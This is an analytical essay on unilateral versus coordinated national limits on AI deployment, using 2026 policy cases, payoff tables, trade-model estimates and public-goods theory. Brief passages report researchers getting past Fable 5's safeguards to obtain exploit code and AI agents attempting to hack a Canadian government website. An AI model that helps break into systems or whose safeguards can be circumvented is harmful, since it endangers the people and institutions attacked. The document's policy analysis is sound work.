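# Limiting AI Deployment Alone or Together: Spillovers, Free-Riding and Safety Between Countries

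## National limits on AI deployment and their effects abroad

AI deployment policy is a government's rules on whether, when and how companies may release AI systems and people may use them. Development policy, by contrast, covers how those systems are built, including the chips, the research and the computer runs that train a model. Nearly all deployment rules are national or, in Europe, regional, but a developer can serve customers on every continent with the same model.

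A government that considers a new AI system dangerous can delay or restrict it at home while other countries continue to deploy it. Its hospitals, programmers and firms then go without the system, and if the developer is a domestic company, it loses sales. How much safer this makes the country depends a good deal on what other countries do, and part of the safety benefit goes to people abroad who gave up nothing for it.

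In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described most risk management as still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn parts of it into law. By the end of November, the US government had forced one leading developer to switch off its newest models and had slowed another's release, and China had drafted export controls on its own best models. By then, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, was asking the industry to slow down but rejecting a full stop because he feared authoritarian states would build AI first.

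### Forms of deployment policy

China requires a chatbot to pass a test before launch by refusing at least 95 percent of the prompts that could draw out unwanted answers, according to 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, a Russian-language summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Many of those prompts are politically sensitive, so some of what a government restricts in the name of safety has little to do with the kind of safety people abroad would care about.

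The European Union specialises in banning particular uses of AI. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, lists practices that nobody may carry out in the Union, and in 2026 lawmakers added the making of non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the additions through by the wrong procedure.

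A government can also limit who gets access to a system without banning it. On 26 June 2026, the American developer OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only around 20 companies at the US government's request, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, after further government testing.

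Withdrawing an AI system from the market is a blunter measure. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

Finally, limits on pace delay the release of a finished system. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a voluntary version, under which developers can give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly authorizes no mandatory licensing, and when the GPT-5.6 restrictions ended, a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that decisions on release "rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's account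 of a phone call in which the Commerce Secretary warned Altman not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. A definition of deployment policy limited to statutes would miss the GPT-5.6 case, so it makes sense to include official requests that a company cannot comfortably refuse.

### Bans on use and bans at the source

Deployment and development are hard to separate within AI companies. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build later ones. This limits use in order to slow development. For a government, however, the distinction between banning a use at home and banning a release at the source is more important.

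A domestic ban on using an AI system applies only inside the territory, so the developer can still sell the system abroad. Such a ban can protect people at home, but not those on whom a foreign buyer uses the system. EDRi pointed out that the original AI Act let European companies export systems forbidden in Europe. Amnesty International, in *EU: Bloc's decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act*, called this a double standard, with AI for social scoring as its example. The 2026 amendments did not close the gap.

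Stopping deployment at the source has much wider effects, sometimes wider than intended. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order of 12 June covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access to the models as well. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

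For the order to work, Anthropic had to host the model itself, so that customers never held a copy, and customers had to be unable to get the same dangerous capability elsewhere. Only the first condition was clearly met. Anthropic does host its model, whereas the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and no government can recall those copies. The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic claimed that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but if its claim is right, the government removed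 Fable 5 from every market in the world without removing the capability from any of them.

China's draft controls reverse the European position. They would let a model run freely at home but withhold its weights and source code from foreigners if it passes thresholds such as two trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain or, as Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, certain services that foreigners reach through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The Commerce Ministry gives misuse against critical infrastructure as a reason for the controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points to another possible motive, noting that China has lately used the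 same catalogue mostly for technologies that give it leverage over other countries, such as rare-earth processing. Both motives may be real, and it matters to foreigners which one guides licensing decisions.

### Four kinds of spillover

A spillover is an effect, good or bad, of one country's policy on people in another. When AI causes harm across borders, limits in the country where it is developed can protect people elsewhere. In September 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, tried to hack a Canadian government website. KTVU reports that Transluce, a research lab, would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI but saw tactics consistent with earlier activity it had traced to OpenAI's agents. If the agents were OpenAI's, an American rule on how OpenAI runs them would have protected Canadians, but a Canadian ban on using them would not have.

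Restricted activity can also move to other countries. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might shift their work to a place with looser rules. He describes this as a possible mechanism and does not count the firms that have done it.

A national limit on deployment may give foreign rivals an advantage. While Fable 5 was off the market, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, a law-firm article, presents these releases alongside the American switch-off. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the switch-off caused the releases, since such models take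 longer than three weeks to train. Customers changing suppliers would be better evidence of a lasting effect. President Macron of France warned of something similar at the G7 summit in June, saying that an America able to cut off access overnight would hurt its own AI companies and the economies that build on them.

AI rules can also benefit people outside the places that adopt them. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and the Japanese company TIMEWELL notes that this includes Japanese firms. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* observes that differing rules can force developers to build several variants of a model, which costs money. A Japanese firm might stay out of the European market, or it might avoid the extra cost by building one version to the European standard, which would give its customers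 in Japan safeguards that their own legislature had not enacted.

### A two-country example

Some of the safety that comes from limiting AI deployment is a public good, meaning that nobody can stop others from benefiting and one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's. An example would be a lower chance that AI agents bring down payment systems around the world. A domestic ban on social scoring is different because its benefits stay with the residents who bear its burdens.

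In a hypothetical example, two countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrain the release of a risky kind of AI system or continue with it. A country that restrains release loses $6 billion in uses and sales, but its restraint produces safety worth $4 billion to itself and $4 billion to the other country.

| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
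| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both countries limit deployment, each gains 8 in safety (4 from its own limits and 4 from the other's) and gives up 6, for a net gain of 2. If only A limits deployment, it gains 4 and gives up 6, for a net loss of 2, while B gains 4 and gives up nothing. B is then free-riding, which means sharing in a benefit while leaving the burden to someone else.

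A country's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, taking the other country's choice as fixed. If B restrains, A gets 2 by restraining and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −2 by restraining and 0 by continuing. A therefore continues in either case, and the same is true of B, so both end up in the bottom right-hand corner of the table with 0. This is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Both countries would prefer the top left-hand corner, where both restrain and each gets 2, but neither can bring about that outcome by itself.

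The result depends on the numbers. If A values each country's restraint at 7 instead of 4, perhaps because it has more computer systems to protect, it gains 1 by restraining alone and will do so whatever B does. B still free-rides. A restrains when its own share of the safety is worth more than what it gives up, regardless of the benefit to foreigners. If the original numbers hold but half of what A restricts reappears in B, A's restraint yields only 2 of safety to each country. A ends up at −4 and B at 2 (leaving aside what B earns from the new business), so the two together are worse off than if A had done nothing.

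### Better for whom, and compared with what

In the original table, restraint by A alone makes each country safer by 4 and raises their combined payoff from 0 to 2, but it does not leave A better off overall. People who disagree about acting alone are often answering different questions: whether it improves safety, whether it benefits the two countries together, or whether it benefits the country that acts. Anyone who claims that restraint "works" therefore needs to say for whom.

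An assessment of a national limit also has to state what the limit is being compared with. Restraint by country A alone gives each country 4 more units of safety than no restraint and 4 fewer than joint restraint. In the Fable 5 case, the natural comparison is with a world in which the model stayed on sale while Anthropic fixed the fault. During the suspension, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government could fairly take some credit for that, but a warning and a deadline might have led to the same fix without an 18-day ban, and nobody tested that alternative.

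Limiting deployment has drawbacks besides lost revenue. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that government control over access keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and from partners abroad. If that is right, a restriction meant to improve safety also reduces it in some ways. Judging a national limit therefore requires estimating how much it changes the risk to people at home and to people abroad, compared with a stated alternative, and what each group gives up for it.

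### Four degrees of coordination

The alternatives to acting alone differ in how many countries join and what they promise one another. Under full coordination, every country able to release the risky systems accepts limits on them. The rules need not be identical. Brookings argues that countries legitimately differ in legal tradition and economic structure, and that cooperation should not mean complete harmonisation. The payoffs depend on every country accepting some loss and none offering a way around the limits.

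In a partial coalition, some countries restrain together and others stay out. The EU is an example, since it has one AI law for all its members but cannot regulate other countries' home markets. A third country, C, can be added to the table with the same costs and benefits. If A and B restrain together, each still gets 2, so they benefit even without C. But C gets 8 by staying out and would get only 6 by joining, even though A and B would also get 6 each if it joined.

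Conditional restraint is a promise by one country to hold back if another does. It can change the outcome without changing the payoffs. If A commits itself to do whatever B does, B can no longer continue while A restrains. B must choose between a payoff of 2 if both restrain and 0 if neither does, so it restrains. This works only if B believes the promise and A can see what B is doing, which is difficult when much of the risky use happens inside companies' data centres. A country could also adopt a limit alone, for a year for example, and renew it only if others follow.

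Unconditional restraint applies whatever other countries do. The June order against Anthropic is an example. It required nothing of China or the European Union, and the US government lifted it after Anthropic changed its safeguards, even though no other government had acted.

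## Who gains from safety and who gains from AI use

In the two-country table, a country bears the whole economic loss from restraining AI deployment, while half of the resulting safety goes abroad. Both assumptions can be wrong. If all the safety stayed at home, country A would have no reason to care what B did. And if A could get the economic benefits of AI by trading with a country that used it, A would lose very little by restraining its own deployment.

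### Excludable and rivalrous goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give an oil reserve as an example of a good with both properties and a stable climate as an example of one with neither. Fish in the open ocean are rivalrous, but it is hard to keep other fleets away from them. A satellite network is excludable, because the operator can cut off a customer, but barely rivalrous, because one more customer takes little from the rest. Economists call such goods club goods.

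The income from using AI is mostly private. If an Irish insurer processes claims faster with AI, the extra income goes to its owners, staff and customers. A Portuguese insurer that doesn't use AI gets none of it, and may lose business. Developers can deny others access to a model they host, but not to one whose weights are open. Even when a model is free, a country earns income from it only once its firms use it.

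A lower chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is a public good, which in these terms is neither excludable nor rivalrous.

### Sorting harms by their reach

How much of the safety benefit reaches other countries depends on the harm. A useful test is whether the victims' own government could have prevented the harm with its own rules.

A country can usually protect its own residents from biased AI decisions without other countries' cooperation. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly turns down loan applicants from one ethnic group. The applicants live where the bank lends, so their government can forbid the system whatever neighbouring countries allow. It can do this even if the developer is foreign, because it can refuse imported systems too, though a government that wants to score its own citizens won't. Local job loss looks similar. When a call centre replaces its staff with AI, the national government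 can slow the change or compensate the people who lose their jobs.

Countries partly share the risks of AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks. A scammer in one country can use AI to imitate the voice of a pensioner's grandson in another. The pensioner's government can make banks delay suspicious payments, but it can't control the scammer's tools. Such rules reduce the harm at home, and restraint in the country that releases the tool would reduce it further for potential victims in every country.

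Some harms are global. One is an engineered pandemic, an outbreak of a disease that somebody designed or altered, perhaps with AI's help. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Blomquist and colleagues count catastrophic incidents from uncontrolled AI and the failure of infrastructure that depends on AI among the risks that have no borders. They also point out that contagious diseases cross borders regardless of national measures. Even the country with the strictest AI rules would be exposed to a pathogen released elsewhere.

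How far a harm spreads across borders changes the incentives even when the total amount of safety stays the same. In the two-country example, A's restraint produced safety worth $8 billion, 4 in each country, at a cost to A of 6. If the harm were purely domestic, A would get all 8. It would then gain 2 from restraint whatever B did, and the same would be true of B, so both would restrain without any agreement. A acts alone as long as more than 6 of the 8, or three quarters, stays in A. A rule against biased lending passes that test easily, and rules against fraud could go either way.

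The size of the harm also matters. If A's restraint were worth 100 in total instead of 8, A would need only a little over 6 percent of the benefit to gain overall. So a large country might rationally act alone against a global catastrophe even if most of the benefit went to foreigners. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's term for this, "privileged group", which refers to actors with enough at stake to provide a public good by themselves.

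On this sorting, only the partly shared and the global harms make restraint an international matter, but the boundaries can shift. Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with local or national problems and only later became international. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for instance, led to American reforms that eventually fed into international standards. They suggest that AI safety could grow the same way, with national rules as the building blocks. That seems reasonable for unreliable infrastructure, but it relies on early accidents being small enough to learn from, and the first accident with an engineered pathogen might not be small. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that adding safety measures and coordinating countries would be far more difficult after deployment, which is hard to reconcile with starting locally and scaling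 up.

### The economic value of AI use

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI use will add to incomes in different countries over the next ten years. The researchers work at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and at Harvard. Their model covers 76 countries and 45 sectors, but they report results only for the OECD and the G20 group of large economies because their estimates for the remaining countries are rough.

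AI enters the model as a gain in productivity, meaning more output from the same labour and capital. For each sector in each country, the authors multiply three numbers:

- the improvement AI brings to a task it can help with, which they set at 30 percent on the basis of experiments in areas such as coding and customer service;
- the share of the sector's tasks that AI can help with;
- the expected rise, over ten years, in the share of firms that use AI in their core business.

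If AI raises productivity by 30 percent on the tasks it helps with, a sector where it can help with half the tasks and adoption rises by 40 percentage points would see productivity go up by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6 percent, over the decade. The paper's own estimates range from about 1 percent in farming and fishing to more than 10 percent in finance and IT services.

Adoption varies much more between countries than exposure does. The paper estimates that about 4 percent of firms in the average OECD country used AI intensively in their core business in 2024, with Ireland at about 7 percent and Mexico at about 0.2 percent. It assumes that adoption will follow the S-shaped curve of earlier technologies, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. On that assumption, adoption within ten years reaches 30 to 60 percent in leaders such as Ireland, Korea and the United States, and 2 to 10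 percent in Mexico and Colombia.

The productivity gains then go into a model of world trade in which prices, wages and trade flows adjust until supply equals demand in every market. In the central scenario, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did and adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person, depending on the country. The upper figure compounds to nearly 10 percent more income after a decade. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom of the range, and Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top because they have large financial and technology sectors. If AI spread only as fast as electricity did, and could help with fewer tasks, the range would be 0.03 to 0.4 points. If it spread as fast as mobile phones, the range would be 0.2 to 1.2 points.

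The figure for China is especially uncertain, which matters because China's decisions on AI affect other countries. The paper's statistical method implies that very few Chinese firms use AI intensively, while several informal surveys put Chinese adoption about 50 percent above the American level. The paper mostly relies on the surveys, and on that assumption China and India gain between 0.4 and 1 point a year across the scenarios.

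### One country abstains

Filippucci and colleagues then took one country at a time and assumed that it used no AI while every other country adopted AI at the central pace. The abstaining country could gain only through trade. For the median OECD country, that gain was about 0.03 percentage points a year, or roughly 0.3 percent after a decade. Someone on $50,000 a year would end up about $150 better off. In a country at the top of the central range that used AI like everyone else, the same person would gain close to $5,000.

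Two effects of trade almost cancel out. AI makes foreign goods and services cheaper, so the abstaining country's consumers can buy more and its firms pay less for supplies. But foreign firms also become cheaper competitors. If Britain abstained, a London bank's costs would not fall as its rivals' did, and it would have to match their lower prices or lose customers at home and abroad. The estimated loss from weaker competitiveness is about 0.2 points a year for Britain and Israel, which specialise in finance and IT services. That is about a quarter of the total these countries would gain by adopting AI with everyone else.

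Countries that export oil, gas or metals face a similar problem, because buyers switch easily between suppliers of the same commodity. Ireland, whose economy is extremely open, would still gain 0.14 points a year without using AI. Luxembourg is even more open but would gain only 0.03 points, because AI-exposed services make up about three quarters of its exports.

In a short summary of the study, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues conclude that countries cannot "free ride" on foreign AI adoption. Their number supports that conclusion, but not the common argument that abstaining alone is ruinous and abstaining together is cheap. AI is the only source of extra income in the model, so no country would gain anything if all of them abstained. The median country is therefore very slightly richer if it abstains alone than if the whole world abstains with it. Almost all of what it gives up is the productivity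 its own firms would have gained, which it loses in either case. Abstaining together is safer, but on these figures it doesn't lower the economic cost.

A government that cares about its position relative to others will see it differently. Yıldırım's *AI and Trade* applied the same model to Europe and estimated that the EU's share of world income would fall by 2.5 to 4.1 percent if it lagged behind its trading partners in using AI. Europeans could still become richer while the rest of the world grew faster. Whether the smaller share counts as a loss depends on what the government wants the income for, since relative income matters more for military power than for pensions.

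### What the experiment leaves out

The abstaining country in the experiment uses no AI, a far stricter limit than any government discussed so far has attempted. The American order of June 2026 removed two models for less than three weeks. Most of the gains in the study come from everyday work such as writing code and answering customers, and its judgments about which tasks AI could help with are based on the language models of 2023 and software built on them. A country could hold back a dangerous new model and keep most of those gains if older models did the same work. The study doesn't divide the gains by type of model, so it doesn't show how much a narrower limit would reduce them.

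Filippucci and colleagues count what firms gain by using AI but not what developers earn by selling it, so their model omits part of what a country with large AI developers would lose from a restriction. If the United States or China restricted release at the source, it would also lose foreign sales. They use trade data from 2019 and assume that AI leaves the employment rate unchanged.

The model also contains no safety harms. A footnote lists manipulative algorithms and AI-enabled cyberattacks as things that could reduce the gains, but gives no figure for either. Abstaining therefore brings losses in the experiment and no benefits. Any safety rule that slowed adoption would look like a pure loss in such a model, so the 0.03 figure, which leaves out the benefits of safety, cannot show that restraint is a mistake.

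### Private costs and shared benefits

A country can free-ride on other countries' safety, but hardly on their use of AI. If the United States holds back a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, Portugal becomes safer without doing anything. If the United States uses AI to make its banks more efficient, Portugal gets somewhat cheaper financial services and tougher competition. A country that limits its AI use therefore tends to bear the losses itself but share the safety gains with others, as in the two-country table.

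In a short article, Yıldırım argues that Europe cannot free-ride its way to growth on foreign AI, but suggests that other economies may benefit from the EU's AI Act. He asks whether the Act's benefits make up for slower adoption, but he estimates only the cost of the delay and leaves any benefits to other economies out of his calculation.

Some of the economic gains from AI use also reach other countries, however. When everyone adopts AI, foreign productivity gains account for up to half of the total benefit in Central and Eastern European members of the OECD, and for even more in some Latin American ones. If a leading AI user such as the United States held back, Mexico would lose some of its cheaper imports. Its firms might also lose a chance to learn from American suppliers how to use AI. Filippucci and colleagues modeled this kind of learning from foreign suppliers in a separate scenario,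 and Mexico's projected gains tripled. They chose the strength of the effect to illustrate fast catching-up, and a version based on evidence from patents gave much smaller effects. In either case, some of the economic loss from American restraint would fall on people in other countries who had no say in it.

### Layoffs and lost customers

Job losses can spill over too, even though they look like a domestic harm. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a sector of identical firms that each decide how many workers to replace with AI. Workers are also customers, so each layoff reduces sales for every firm in the sector, but only the firm that automates gets the saving.

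With the paper's illustrative values and a wage of $100, AI does the job for $30, which saves the firm $70. The laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the missing $70 in the sector, so the sector's sales fall by $35. If the sector has seven firms, the one that automates loses only $5 of these sales, and its six rivals lose the other $30.

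Each further job is harder to automate than the one before, so the firms stop short of replacing everybody. Acting separately, they automate 65 percent of jobs, whereas 35 percent would maximise their combined profit. The gap between the two shares is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where ℓ is the sales lost per automated job (35), N is the number of firms (7) and k measures how steeply the difficulty of automating rises (100). Owners and workers are both worse off at 65 percent than at 35 percent. A promise among the firms wouldn't help, since 65 percent is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. The proposed remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that rivals lose, which is $30 here.

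The model has no countries, but its formula for a group of cooperating firms suggests how the argument might extend to them. Suppose four of the seven firms are in country A, three are in country B, and all seven sell to the same customers. If A's government looked after only its own firms, it would count $20 of the $35 in lost sales and hold automation to 50 percent. B's firms would stay at 65 percent and benefit from the sales that A's restraint preserved. This is free-riding again, but on sales rather than safety. It would apply to AI that replaces workers in industries that sell across borders, and much less to hairdressers and restaurants, whose customers live nearby.

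It is hard to know how much weight to give this result. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. The layoffs are evidence that firms automate, but they don't show that the lost wages depress rivals' sales. The result also depends on laid-off workers earning less afterwards. If they moved into better-paid work, firms would automate too little instead of too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in earlier waves suffered large and lasting losses of income.

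The trade study can't settle the question because it holds employment constant, which rules out lost wages. *The AI Layoff Trap* has no foreign trade and measures income in money, without fully counting what cheaper goods are worth to buyers. For now, lost demand is a plausible reason to treat job loss as partly shared between countries, but it is a much weaker reason for international restraint than a pandemic.

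### Safety that stays with those who pay for it

Some safety is wholly or mostly private. A hospital that secures its computers against AI-assisted attacks mainly protects its own patients. Others benefit a little, because attackers have fewer machines from which to launch further attacks, but the hospital has good reason to pay for the work on its own.

Knowledge of how to test a model for dangerous abilities is closer to a club good. A government can share its tests with allies and withhold them from everyone else, and the allies' use of the tests doesn't limit its own. Access to a strong model for defensive work can also be restricted to a chosen group. The companies that got GPT-5.6 early could use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems before most others could.

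Blomquist and colleagues separate the public good from the tools that provide it. Everybody benefits from a low risk of catastrophe, but the computing power, specialist staff and testing methods that help to achieve it are often scarce, secret or both. Countries may keep these tools to themselves to preserve a technological lead, even when sharing would make everyone safer.

A government acting alone can expect to keep much of the benefit of securing its hospitals and power grid or training its own evaluators, so it doesn't need promises from other countries before it starts. Holding back a dangerous release is harder to justify on national grounds, because so much of the benefit is shared with other countries.

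### AI safety as a global public good

The case for calling AI safety a global public good is that this explains why markets and governments supply too little of it. A developer pays for safety measures but cannot charge most of the people who benefit. Similarly, a government that funds safety cannot charge the other countries that benefit, and Blomquist and colleagues add that it may fear its rivals will spend their money on offensive AI instead. The sixteen authors, who work in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, don't all endorse every point, and they recommend no particular policy. They also worry about the effects that calling safety a global public good could have.

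Their first concern is that safety work and more capable AI are hard to separate. Research into how a model reaches its answers may help developers control it, but may also help them build a more powerful one. A state that shares its safety research could therefore strengthen a rival. They call this the "safety-capability paradox". Accident response procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content reveal little that would help a rival, while research on making advanced systems follow human intentions is much harder to share safely. The paradox is also more of an obstacle to sharing research than to limiting deployment, because a country that delays a release reveals no technical secrets, though it may lose customers to its rivals.

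The paper also warns that if safety becomes everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems, and are best placed to make them safe, can more easily avoid blame. Companies might also invest less in safety research if others expected them to give the results away. The paper recommends matching the remedy to the problem. Countries shouldn't spend years negotiating a treaty about something a single developer could fix, or rely on individual firms for something that requires countries to coordinate. By that standard, the fault in Anthropic's Fable 5 was for the company and its own government to fix, unless Anthropic was right that other developers' models had the same ability.

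Equity is the remaining worry, because countries that use AI but don't build it share the dangers and have little say over the rules. Blomquist and colleagues compare their position to that of developing countries in climate negotiations, which feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. The United Nations climate convention addressed this with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share the task but richer ones are expected to do more. A similar principle for AI would have to deal with countries like Mexico and Colombia, which have little AI income of their own to give up. They gain at most about 0.2 points a year in any of the trade study's main scenarios. Much of that gain comes from AI use in other countries, so they would lose some of it if the United States limited AI. They would also get some of the safety, but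 nobody has yet estimated whether they would be better off overall.

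## How national safety efforts add up, and why countries free-ride

Safety efforts don't always add up as they do in the two-country table, where each country's restraint makes both countries safer by 4, whatever the other one does. If five countries can each build a model that would help someone design a pathogen, and one of them lets a developer publish the weights, the other four gain very little by withholding theirs. And if one country discovers a reliable way to stop models from giving that kind of help and publishes the method, nobody else has to discover it.

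*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983), an economics paper on voluntary contributions, named these cases. The level of a sum good is the total of everyone's contributions. The level of a weakest-link good is the smallest contribution, and the level of a best-shot good is the largest.

Barrett's 2007 book *Why cooperate?* applied the distinction to countries. Slowing climate change is roughly a sum good. In a review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) remarks that Monaco could stay out of the effort because it emits too little to matter. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, since it fails unless every country takes part. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one country with a working missile system protects everybody.

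Blomquist and colleagues find all three kinds of good in AI safety. They treat the joint development of safety standards as a sum good, and basic monitoring in every country that builds or uses AI as a weakest-link good. Their best-shot examples are technical breakthroughs, such as better ways to prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended. Classifying standards development as a sum good is debatable, because a single committee could write a good standard, and the sum that matters is the number of countries that apply it.

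### When restraint adds up

Preventing accidents with AI agents is a better example of a sum good. If companies in several countries run agents that could disrupt the world's payment systems, each country that limits its own agents removes part of the danger.

Suppose there are N countries, and each chooses an amount of restraint, r. Every unit of restraint, wherever it happens, is worth b to every country. Restraint costs the country that adopts it (c/2)r², so the first limits are cheap and later ones cost more and more. A country's payoff is therefore

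b × (total restraint) − (c/2)r².

A country acting alone gains b from one more unit of restraint, at a cost of about c × r, so it stops when the two are equal, at r = b/c. If all N countries decide together, they count the benefit to all of them, so each adds restraint until c × r equals Nb, at r = Nb/c.

With five countries, b = 2 and c = 1, each country chooses a safety effort of 2 when it acts alone and 10 when all five act together. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for AI. The table also shows what happens when one country behaves differently from the other four.

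| | Total restraint | Payoff to the one country | Payoff to each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose 2 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| All choose 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One chooses 10, four choose 2 | 18 | −14 | 34 |
| One chooses 2, four choose 10 | 42 | 82 | 34 |

Countries acting alone show some restraint, whereas the two-country table allowed only all or nothing. But they supply only a fifth of what would be best for them as a group. With N countries the share is one Nth, so the shortfall grows with the number of countries. An agreement on 10 is fragile because a country that quietly drops back to 2 raises its payoff from 50 to 82. Barrett (1999) calls decentralization "fatal to the collective good" in a single round of this kind of game, but countries that deal with each other repeatedly have more options.

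The cost of restraint matters as much as its benefit. Governments succeeded in limiting the chemicals that damage the ozone layer but did much worse with greenhouse gases. Barrett attributes this difference to the design of the two treaties. Anomaly adds that the chemicals had cheap substitutes, while fossil fuels did not. If the cost parameter c falls from 1 to 0.5 in the example, each country acting alone raises its restraint from 2 to 4. The AI equivalent of a cheap substitute would be an older, safer model that can do most of the same tasks.

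In this model every unit of restraint is worth the same, so a country chooses 2 whatever the others do. More realistically, a country that already feels fairly safe will value further safety less. Suppose a unit is worth 4 to each country when there is no restraint, and its value falls steadily to 2 when the total reaches 10. Acting alone, each of the five countries still chooses 2. But if one commits to 7, the others cut back to about 1.4 each, and the total rises from 10 to only 12.8. Their cuts offset more than two fifths of the first country's extra effort, even though the countries in the example are not rivals and no activity has moved abroad.

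### Weakest links and the problem of assurance

The release of open weights is the clearest weakest-link case in AI. Once one country lets a developer publish a dangerous model, stricter rules elsewhere don't protect anyone from it. Anthropic made much the same complaint about the Fable 5 order.

Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original paper, writes the rule as X = min xᵢ, where X is the amount of the good that everyone gets and xᵢ is the contribution of party i. To compare this with the sum case, keep the same five countries and the same costs, but let each country gain 10 for every unit by which the lowest level of restraint rises. (That is also what each gained in the sum case when all five added a unit.)

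Suppose all five countries are at 4. Each gets 40 in safety and gives up 8, for a payoff of 32. A country that moves up to 5 alone gets no extra safety, since the lowest level is still 4, and its payoff falls to 27.5. If it moves down to 3, it lowers everyone's safety, including its own, and its payoff falls to 25.5. So it stays at 4. The same reasoning works at any common level from 0 to 10, so each of these levels is a Nash equilibrium. The five countries can therefore stay at 0, where they get nothing, even though each would get 50 if they were all at 10.

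No country gains by free-riding here, because doing less than the others reduces its own safety. But each country lacks assurance that the others will do their part. If they could all see one another's restraint, they could reach 10 together without any threat of punishment, whereas in the sum case each would still want to drop back to 2.

If a single country stays at 2, perhaps because it doesn't believe in the danger, the other four do best by choosing 2 as well, for a payoff of 18 each. Any country that stays at 10 gets −30.

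Hirshleifer argued that voluntary contributions fall closer to the ideal for weakest-link goods than for sum goods. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. As predicted, subjects free-rode least with weakest-link goods and most with best-shot goods.

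I would not expect governments to do as well as the people in those experiments.

In the experiments, players moved in turn, so a later player could match what an earlier one had done. But a government usually can't see what goes on inside another country's data centres, or know how much restraint would cost its rivals. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* shows that when each player knows only its own costs, a weakest-link good still has several equilibria, even among players who start out alike, and the best of them is inefficient.

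It is also debatable how much of AI safety follows the weakest-link rule. Blomquist and colleagues apply it to every country where people develop or deploy AI, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. But only a few countries can build the most capable models, so the release of such models depends on only those few. Withholding the best model also has some value even if a somewhat weaker one is published, because the weaker one gives an attacker somewhat less help.

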